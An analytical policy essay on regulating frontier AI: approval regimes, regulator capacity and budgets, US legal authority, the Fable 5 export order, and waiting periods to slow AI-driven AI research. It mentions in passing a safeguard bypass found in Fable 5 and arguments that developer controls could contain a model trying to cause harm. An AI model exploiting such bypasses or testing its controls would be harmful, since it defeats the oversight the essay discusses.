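Westover and Sheffield's central claim is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. They expect such cases to be complicated and to rely on judgements without clear principles behind them. Companies and governments would be under great pressure to keep going, and auditors with no agreed standard would find it hard to resist that pressure, so they would approve dangerous models. This could be worse than having no approval system, because approval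 would reassure people who might otherwise have demanded stronger action.

They have a second argument, which would apply even if the tests were perfect. They imagine a magic box that always knows whether deploying a model in a certain way would cause direct harm. They think it would still be a mistake to slow down only when the box gives a warning, for several reasons:

- Someone could steal the company's methods or a model that it had decided not to deploy.
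- A company that waits until it is close to the danger may not manage to stop in time.
- Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, and a sudden pause might leave too little time to negotiate.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid outside deployment and revealing tests, so the public would know less about what the models can do.

This second argument is strong against laws that apply only from a model's release. It is weaker against a regime whose checks start before training, because the regulator could refuse a training run over poor security. Amodei's outline also covers more than deployment decisions.

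The central claim is a problem for every version of approval. But the conclusion that dangerous models would be approved also depends on the political prediction that auditors will give in. That prediction is plausible, given how quickly the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. A stubborn authority, though, would approve no capable models if nobody could prove they were safe. Westover and Sheffield mention this risk as a lesser worry, because the system might pause development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first.

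Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to track and forecast risk from the ability to hold capabilities back. Approval regulation makes restraint depend on risk assessment, because officials must judge a company's model to decide how much to restrain the company. Westover and Sheffield want governments to begin with restraints that don't require judging each model, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, while researchers develop better risk assessment. They think incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have already shown that continuing at full speed is unsafe, and that governments don't need to wait for a verdict on each model.

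### Refusing when the evidence is poor

Supporters of requiring approval can answer that the company bears the burden of proof, so the regulator refuses when the evidence is poor. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman accepted something like this in a memo on 30 November. Ya Libnan reports that they want shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with companies having to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

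The burden of proof matters most when measurements are missing. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, objects that Amodei's plan relies on capability thresholds that can't yet be measured reliably because the measures are still in development. He argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that the government can't enforce a block until those measures exist. This objection is serious if officials have to show that a model has crossed a threshold, but much less serious if the developer has to show that the model is still below it, since a missing measurement then delays the developer rather than the government.

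But refusal by default may cause a very long delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, an honest authority would keep refusing the most capable models for years. Legislators who voted for a safety check would in effect have enacted a pause, and might abandon the law once they realised this.

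A developer could argue for approval without proving that its model has good intentions, by showing either that the model is too weak to do serious harm or that the company's controls would stop it even if it tried. The first argument is the easiest to test, and a regulator could use it to approve many models today. As models become more capable, the first argument stops working and the second becomes harder to make. Approval is therefore most practical for weaker models, which need it least. This is compatible with Westover and Sheffield's claim about models capable enough to be dangerous.

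Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers the risk of catastrophe fairly low and is cautious about new regulation. He thinks evaluating internal models before they help develop their successors is more practical than banning recursive self-improvement, which is hard to define. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Better tests can't fully answer this, because reasonable people may agree that a model carries a 1% risk and disagree about whether to allow it. Elected legislators should set the limit, and evaluators should estimate whether a model exceeds it.

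### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in the company could give the authority better evidence. An outside tester may see Heron for only a few weeks, while an embedded evaluator can also follow its training, read about failed experiments and check whether staff respond to alarms. Amodei suggests that legislators look to bank supervision, where the law already provides for similar outside scrutiny.

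Incident records would be especially useful. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in their own experiments. Evaluators could use such records much as drug regulators use reports of side effects, to estimate how often each kind of failure happens and whether a fix has worked. The records would be less useful for predicting a catastrophe, which might have different causes from the small failures.

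Evaluators would also hear what the staff think. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to Axios reporting reprinted by Ya Libnan. They could be wrong, but an authority deciding whether to approve one of those models would want to know their reasons, and the disagreement might be missing from a formal safety case.

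In the screening example, a second independent test cut the chance that at least one of 20 approved models was dangerous from 21% to 5%. Embedded evaluators can achieve a similar reduction only if their evidence fails for different reasons from the original test. If they mostly repeat that test, they will miss the same models. They also have to judge independently of the company. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

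### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating mainly companies rather than models. The law would apply to large developers based on, for example, their total annual spending on AI research. This would avoid having to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered.

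A regulator would find this difficult to judge, partly because a model's training compute is not a reliable measure of its capabilities. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming but would almost certainly not have been covered. The same model could also do better on many tasks when given more time to think, without any increase in training compute. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, quotes a 2024 industry letter that made much the same criticism.

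Even counting the FLOP leads to disputes. Legislators have to decide whether to count the work repeated when a company restarts a failed training run from an earlier point, and whether to count the compute another model used to produce training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers can answer such questions, but they also think states may answer them differently and companies may arrange their training to stay just below the limit.

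Under a company-based law, the regulator could inspect a developer without first deciding whether a fine-tuned Heron was a new model. It could examine how the developer protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. That would address part of Westover and Sheffield's worry about theft, which tests on a single model can't do.

A high spending threshold would also answer an objection from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks argues, as quoted by Ya Libnan, that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, but that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The threshold would exempt most developers of those models, but it might also exempt someone who downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards.

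Regulating companies does less to solve the measurement problem. Inspectors can check whether Heron's developer kept its monitors running, reported incidents and restricted access to the weights. This is easier than establishing how Heron will behave in untested situations, and a careless company is presumably more likely to cause a disaster. But a careful company could still build a dangerous model if nobody knows how to recognise one. Ball and Ramakrishnan see reducing this uncertainty as perhaps the chief task of regulation for now. They leave open how strict the requirements should be, so laws with the same spending threshold could require anything from regular reports to permission before each training run.

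## What staff, money and legal powers would a government need?

A regulator that decides whether to allow each training run needs experts who can judge a developer's evidence, enough money to recruit them, and computers to run its own tests. It also needs access to the developer's models and staff, security to protect what it learns, the legal power to refuse permission, and the ability to decide quickly. Together these make up state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out a policy. No government yet has all of these for frontier AI.

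### The agencies that exist

The main American agency is CAISI, which by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the figure at $15 million because it adds half of a two-year government loan.

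The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent ministry. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

The table compares these bodies with three older American regulators. The older agencies' figures are rounded and date from 2024, before the Trump administration cut thousands of FDA jobs.

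| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Can it forbid a product or activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | A few dozen | $10–15 million | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Over 100 technical staff | About $80 million | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Over 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Yes, through the Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 45,000 | $20 billion | Yes |
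| Food and Drug Administration | 19,000 | $7 billion | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,800 | $950 million | Yes |

Most FAA employees run air traffic control, and only about 7,000 work on safety. The three agencies also oversee thousands of products and sites, so an AI regulator wouldn't need to match their size. But even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the smallest of the three, has more than 60 times CAISI's budget.

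CAISI has also lost two directors since April. Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, that month after four days in the job, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has filled in since.

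In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to reports that prompted a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The center's NIST page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because it had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

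### Three lessons from older regulators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. This greatly reduces the number of engineers the government needs, but it went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and FAA specialists who knew the earlier version did not fully understand the change. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. Congress then tightened the rules on delegation.

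An AI authority could let companies run routine tests, as aviation regulators do, but its own staff would have to understand whatever was new in a model, and companies would have to tell them about late changes. Delegation would save less work than it does in aviation because so much of each frontier model is new.

Before 1992 the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers. It now aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months of accepting them, and fees cover nearly half its budget. Approval can become much faster when the regulator has enough reviewers, and the industry can pay for them. The Institute for Progress estimates that a fully equipped Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need $84 million a year. Six developers sharing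 that equally would pay $14 million each, less than 3% of revenue even for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and moves them after a few years so that they don't become too close to the operator. They see how people behave between formal inspections, as embedded evaluators would at an AI company. Resident inspectors cannot replace the specialists who review applications, so an AI authority would have to budget for both embedded evaluators and application reviewers.

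### A staffing estimate

A rough calculation shows how many specialists step-by-step approval might take. Its inputs are assumptions, not forecasts. Suppose six developers each submit four models a year, and each model needs approval at four checkpoints. The imaginary Heron had five, but an authority might decide on internal deployment and use in AI research together. That makes

6 × 4 × 4 = 96 decisions a year

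If each decision takes 20 person-weeks, for example five specialists working for four weeks, the total is 1,920 person-weeks. A specialist who works 46 weeks a year can do 46 of them, so the authority needs

1,920 / 46 ≈ 42 full-time specialists

This leaves out managers, lawyers, security staff and embedded evaluators. Four evaluators inside each company would add another 24 people.

Twenty person-weeks may be too few. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, two governments and private testers spent thousands of hours probing the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launch. Even 2,000 hours is 50 person-weeks, and safeguards are only one of the things an authority would have to check. The table therefore includes a higher figure. The table's costs use IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year per specialist, covering a $195,200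 salary and overheads.

| Assumptions | Decisions a year | Specialists | Cost of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 96 | 42 | $15 million |
| Releases double | 192 | 83 | $29 million |
| Each decision takes 50 person-weeks | 96 | 104 | $37 million |
| Both | 192 | 209 | $73 million |

Applications would also arrive unevenly. If half of the original 96 came in one quarter, the authority would need 83 specialists for those three months. With only 42, it would build up a backlog, which would delay all the developers if the rules made them wait for a decision.

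On the original estimate, the specialists alone would use up CAISI's budget. But even 209 people is a small number for a government, and Britain already employs more than 100. The estimate is least reliable if AI speeds up its own development, because the number of models to review could double several times while the government was still recruiting. An authority could use AI systems for some of the reviewing, but it would need people to check the results.

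### Recruitment and pay

Recruiting the right 42 people is harder than paying for them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that American hiring procedures are slow and outdated. The salary in IFP's estimate is already at the top of the normal federal scale. IFP thinks senior researchers would need more, which NIST can pay under special rules.

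Britain's experience shows that governments can recruit such people. Its ministers made hiring from frontier companies an official performance target. The AI Security Institute lists among its leaders a chief scientist and a research director who between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some researchers evidently accept lower pay for interesting and influential work. They are less likely to if they might lose the job within days because of a former employer, as Burns did.

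Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. The corps would help in a crisis but less with 96 routine decisions, and many of its members would work for the companies they were assessing. For the EU, Winter and Bullock recommend less bureaucracy in hiring and less pressure to balance the nationalities of recruits.

There is wide agreement that CAISI needs more money. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the center could benefit from more resources. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative America First Policy Institute, calls for more funding and for protection from political turnover.

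The administration has requested much less money, asking Congress for $27 million and 34 new AI posts for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is close to the $26 million IFP considers enough for basic tests of the main risks. The same request would cut NIST's main research account by 42%, largely by ending one-off projects. IFP had suggested that account as another source of money for CAISI.

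### Computers, access and security

Testing a frontier model also takes compute. IFP budgets about 8% of staff and overhead costs for it, which may be too little. The AI Security Institute has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive," according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails at an attack may succeed with more time, which a real attacker might pay for. A law could make developers supply the compute and let the authority's staff control the tests.

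Without such a law, access depends on the developers' goodwill. The British institute has agreements with the main developers, and CAISI has had agreements with companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI. Other agencies may get less access. IFP notes that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after other organisations had it.

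Greater access makes the regulator a target for spies, who would want Heron's weights or even just a detailed description of how its developer trained it. The regulator could leave the weights in the company's data centre and send its staff there, but it would still have to protect their findings. Governments have some advantage here because they have run systems of classified information and security clearances for decades, but clearances slow hiring and exclude many foreign researchers.

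### What the law allows

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2023 that no federal or state body had clear authority to order a moratorium on training large models. That still seems to be true of the United States. The existing powers cover only parts of the problem:

- **The Federal Trade Commission** can punish deception and unfair competition. Villasenor thought it would be an odd choice for a moratorium, since its job is to keep companies competing.
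- **The Defense Production Act** lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Biden administration relied on it for a proposed rule requiring developers to report safety tests and security measures. Some conservatives disputed the legal basis, and the government dropped the proposal after Trump revoked the underlying order.
- **Export control law** lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology.
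- **Executive orders** can direct federal agencies, but they can't create a licence for private companies unless a statute supports it. The same limit applies to the Super Intelligence Force that Trump formed in October, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

A licence or moratorium would need an act of Congress. Congress would rely on the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate business between states. Villasenor pointed out that this power has limits, but an objection on this ground looks weak because frontier developers buy chips and sell services across the country.

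The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a more serious obstacle. Villasenor saw a good but untested argument that anyone who lawfully collects a dataset has a right to train a model on it. Developers could also cite the encryption cases of the 1990s. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals panel held that export controls on encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew the opinion. In *Junger*, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. But programmers write source code partly for one another to read, while nobody reads a model's weights. A government could say that it was regulating the operation of a very large machine, regardless of any text it later produced.

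If judges treated training or releasing a model as speech, they might forbid the strictest form of approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system and held that a censor must decide promptly, go to court quickly and bear the burden of proof. Strict approval regulation puts that burden on the developer and keeps a refusal in force during an appeal. A law would be safer in court if it based refusals on abilities such as hacking rather than on what the model says.

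Since Villasenor wrote, the courts have also made it riskier for an agency to rely on a vague law. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. It had already required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. An act directing an agency to "ensure AI safety" would probably not authorize a moratorium, so Congress would have to grant that power explicitly.

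Yet detailed statutes go out of date. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, whose final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock recommend that legislators let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. To satisfy the courts, Congress could state the agency's power clearly and delegate only technical details like this definition.

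Villasenor's practical objections have weakened. He feared that the government couldn't list the organisations subject to a moratorium, and that nobody would detect violations without a whistleblower. State laws now identify the largest developers, and frontier training runs need too many chips to hide easily. He is still right that small runs are easy to hide, and that the government lacks the staff to check compliance.

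### How long legislation takes

Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The European Union is also slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, so legislators had to add rules for models that the first draft had barely considered. California's SB 53 took effect only about a year after it was introduced, but the state had dropped most of the provisions that would have required a capable regulator.

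After an act passes, the agency still has to write rules and hire staff. A House committee has approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Winter and Bullock say the first step towards a federal system of evaluation is to give the center a legal basis, money and a wider mandate.

### The Fable 5 order

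In June 2026 the US government used existing law to restrict access to two AI models within days of their launch. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5, and to the more powerful Mythos 5 on which it is based, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order rested on the Export Administration Regulations, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026). These rules treat giving sensitive technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

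The letter gave no details of the security concern, which was apparently the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said the flaws found were minor and already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. TechCentral reported that Amazon's researchers once obtained working attack code, which makes the discovery sound more serious. Without a published government analysis, outsiders can't tell which description is fairer.

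Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so a government that withdrew every model with a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments." A government shouldn't cause a halt by accident through a letter to one company, even if people who want a halt might welcome the result.

The government relaxed the order after two weeks by letting some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted all the controls, and began restoring access the next day. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No statute sets out how a model gets such approval. Neither side explained what technical changes, if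 any, had led to the controls being lifted, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government "picking the customers."

The order had mixed results as a test of improvised power. It was extremely fast, partly because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. It also worked, in that Anthropic obeyed within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

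But the order was poorly suited to the danger. If Fable 5 could help attackers, it could help American criminals as well as foreign ones, and the Americans lost access only because Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everyone. By Anthropic's account, the order would have let its American employees keep using both models, even to develop the next ones. Export law restricts who may receive a technology but doesn't stop Americans from building it at home, so it would be a weak basis for a pause in training, although a company with many foreign staff would slow down if they lost access.

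Capacity was also a problem. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, then ordered the suspension days later because of a flaw that someone else had found. An authority with its own specialists could have published a standard before the launch for how serious a bypass had to be to justify a suspension. It could then have checked Amazon's report against that standard in a few days. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

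### Should governments build capacity first?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare now for rules they may need later, an approach they call "radical optionality." They think AI may bring changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the risks will take. They also think governments will eventually have to regulate a technology with such military importance. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will act too late.

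Their programme consists mainly of reports to government, audits, protection for whistleblowers, evaluations, better security and recruitment. The "radical" part is that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that if AI might matter that much, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. Governments would hire more experts than current rules require, so that enough are available in an emergency.

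They don't want strict approval now. In their view, governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and early rules often fail. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also consider a treaty against frontier development a bad idea with no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But they ask people who disagree to support capacity-building anyway, and supporters of a pause have good reason to do so, because someone has to enforce the pause, decide whether its conditions are met and judge the first models after it ends.

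Some critics worry that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to keep regulators in check. They left wider emergency powers out of their programme because a government could abuse them.

A more sceptical view is that government can't keep up however early it starts, and the events of 2026 give this view some support. IFP says that officials had more than a year of warning that models were close to carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Yet when Mythos and GPT-5.5 arrived, the White House still had to set up a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve hurriedly called in the heads of banks. CAISI lost two directors the same year, although almost everyone consulted on its budget wanted it to grow.

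Most of that was a failure of will, since the government knew what the center needed and didn't provide it. The British institute is evidence that a state can build technical expertise when ministers make it a priority. The sceptics have a better case about speed. If AI development keeps accelerating, an agency may have to double its staff every year and train each new group of recruits.

The British institute opened in November 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by about March 2026. An American authority that started from nothing in January 2027 and grew at the same pace would reach that size around May 2029. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for Automated Coder, the point from which it wants governments to slow development aggressively, range from 2027 to 2030. CAISI has a head start, and more money could speed up hiring. If the specialists came too late, officials could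 still enforce a simple limit on training compute, but they would have much more trouble deciding which models to allow, because judging a safety case takes much more expertise than counting chips.

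## How much time would a slowdown short of a halt buy?

Several proposals aim to slow AI development without stopping it, using rules that officials can enforce without judging whether a model is safe. Officials would instead check simple facts, such as when a model finished training or how many chips a company uses for research. Most of these proposals target the use of AI models to speed up the research that produces the next models.

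### The feedback loop

Researchers at an AI company think of an improvement, write the code to test it, run the experiment and interpret the result. Improvements that work go into the next model. If the current model can write the code in an hour instead of a week, the next model arrives sooner, and it will probably be better at writing code too. Progress can then accelerate even if the company hires no one and buys no more chips.

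The company as a whole speeds up much less than individual tasks do. Suppose half the time between two models goes on work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half goes on training runs and decisions that take as long as ever. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

The shares are invented, but they illustrate how employees could feel twelve times as productive while their company's models improve only about twice as fast. Something very similar seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026.

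### How much of the research AI already does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this last figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

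Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another project, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance usually lost with a weak supervisor, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

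The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treats estimates by Anthropic's own staff, which reached twelvefold in informal October polls, as very weak evidence.

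METR's estimate of 1.9 is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so messier work may have sped up less. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

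Even so, the result surprised some people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's public statements had also been more reassuring than its private ones. Its published risk report of August described a marked speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models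 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A law that took effect only once AI had doubled the pace of research would therefore depend on figures that companies keep private and that informed people disagree about.

### Why the loop still needs people

The loop in which AI speeds up AI research would still stop without human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would change soon. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

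Claude's main weakness is judgement about which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic tried to measure this with 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point, asked what to do next, and had another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compare the answer with the person's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so Claude isn't necessarily better than its researchers, but it is improving at the kind of decision people still make.

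The loop could also fade if each improvement were harder to find than the last. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes judgement will improve as steadily as coding has, which is its least supported part.

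### A waiting period for new models

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code that filters data. He thinks the full form, at the other end, would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He suggests drawing the line with a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially," during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the proposal in full.

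Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei says Anthropic may extend the period, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

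The 14 days are a promise that Anthropic can withdraw. Its embedded evaluators could check the promise by looking at what staff use each model for. A legal waiting period would require inspectors to do the same at every frontier company, and they would face the same borderline cases as an authority that approved models for AI research. They would also have to watch for several ways around the rule:

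- A company could make many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable.
- Staff could use a nearly finished version of a model while its training was officially still under way.
- The company could take larger steps, since the rule limits how often a new model takes over the research but not how much better each one is.

The agency could close some of these gaps by starting the clock whenever it found a large gain in capability, whatever the company called the model.

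### A worked example

Suppose a generation takes 120 days from one frontier model to the next, and a law imposes a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range. If nobody can do anything useful towards the next model during the wait, the cycle grows to 195 days. Progress then runs at

120 / 195 ≈ 62%

of its former pace.

A real company would keep working during the wait, since its staff could prepare data, plan experiments and run them with the previous model. If they did half as much as they normally would in that time, the company would lose only 37.5 days, and its pace would be 120 / 157.5, or about 76%. The table gives the new pace for different waits and amounts of overlap between work and waiting.

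| Share of the wait that is as productive as usual | 14 days | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 67% | 62% | 57% |
| Half | 94% | 80% | 76% | 73% |
| Four-fifths | 98% | 91% | 89% | 87% |

METR's figures suggest that the overlap would currently be large. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without any AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. Staff working without any AI would keep roughly three-fifths of their current speed, so a 75-day wait would set them back about 28 days and progress would continue at about 81% of its current pace. Under Amodei's rule they could still use the previous model, so the slowdown would be even smaller.

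The assumed 120 days may also be too long. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August or September, and September or October, respectively. With models a month or two apart, the next one would often arrive before a 75-day wait ended. Research would continue, but staff would often be using a model one or two behind the newest.

A wait matters much more if the loop starts to run away. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each new model halves the work needed to produce the next one, and that nothing useful happens during a wait. The entries are in days:

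| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 134 | 195 |
| 2 | 60 | 74 | 135 |
| 3 | 30 | 44 | 105 |
| 4 | 15 | 29 | 90 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 21.5 | 82.5 |
| Total | 232.5 | 302.5 | 607.5 |

Without a rule, all five generations arrive in under eight months. A 14-day wait adds 70 days, and a 75-day wait adds just over a year. Ignoring overlap is more reasonable in this scenario than it would be today, because each new model is so much faster that older ones would contribute little. Under the 75-day wait, no generation can take less than 75 days, however good the models become.

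### Are the waiting periods too short?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast." Yoon told TechCrunch, in comments reprinted by Common Dreams, that Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today."

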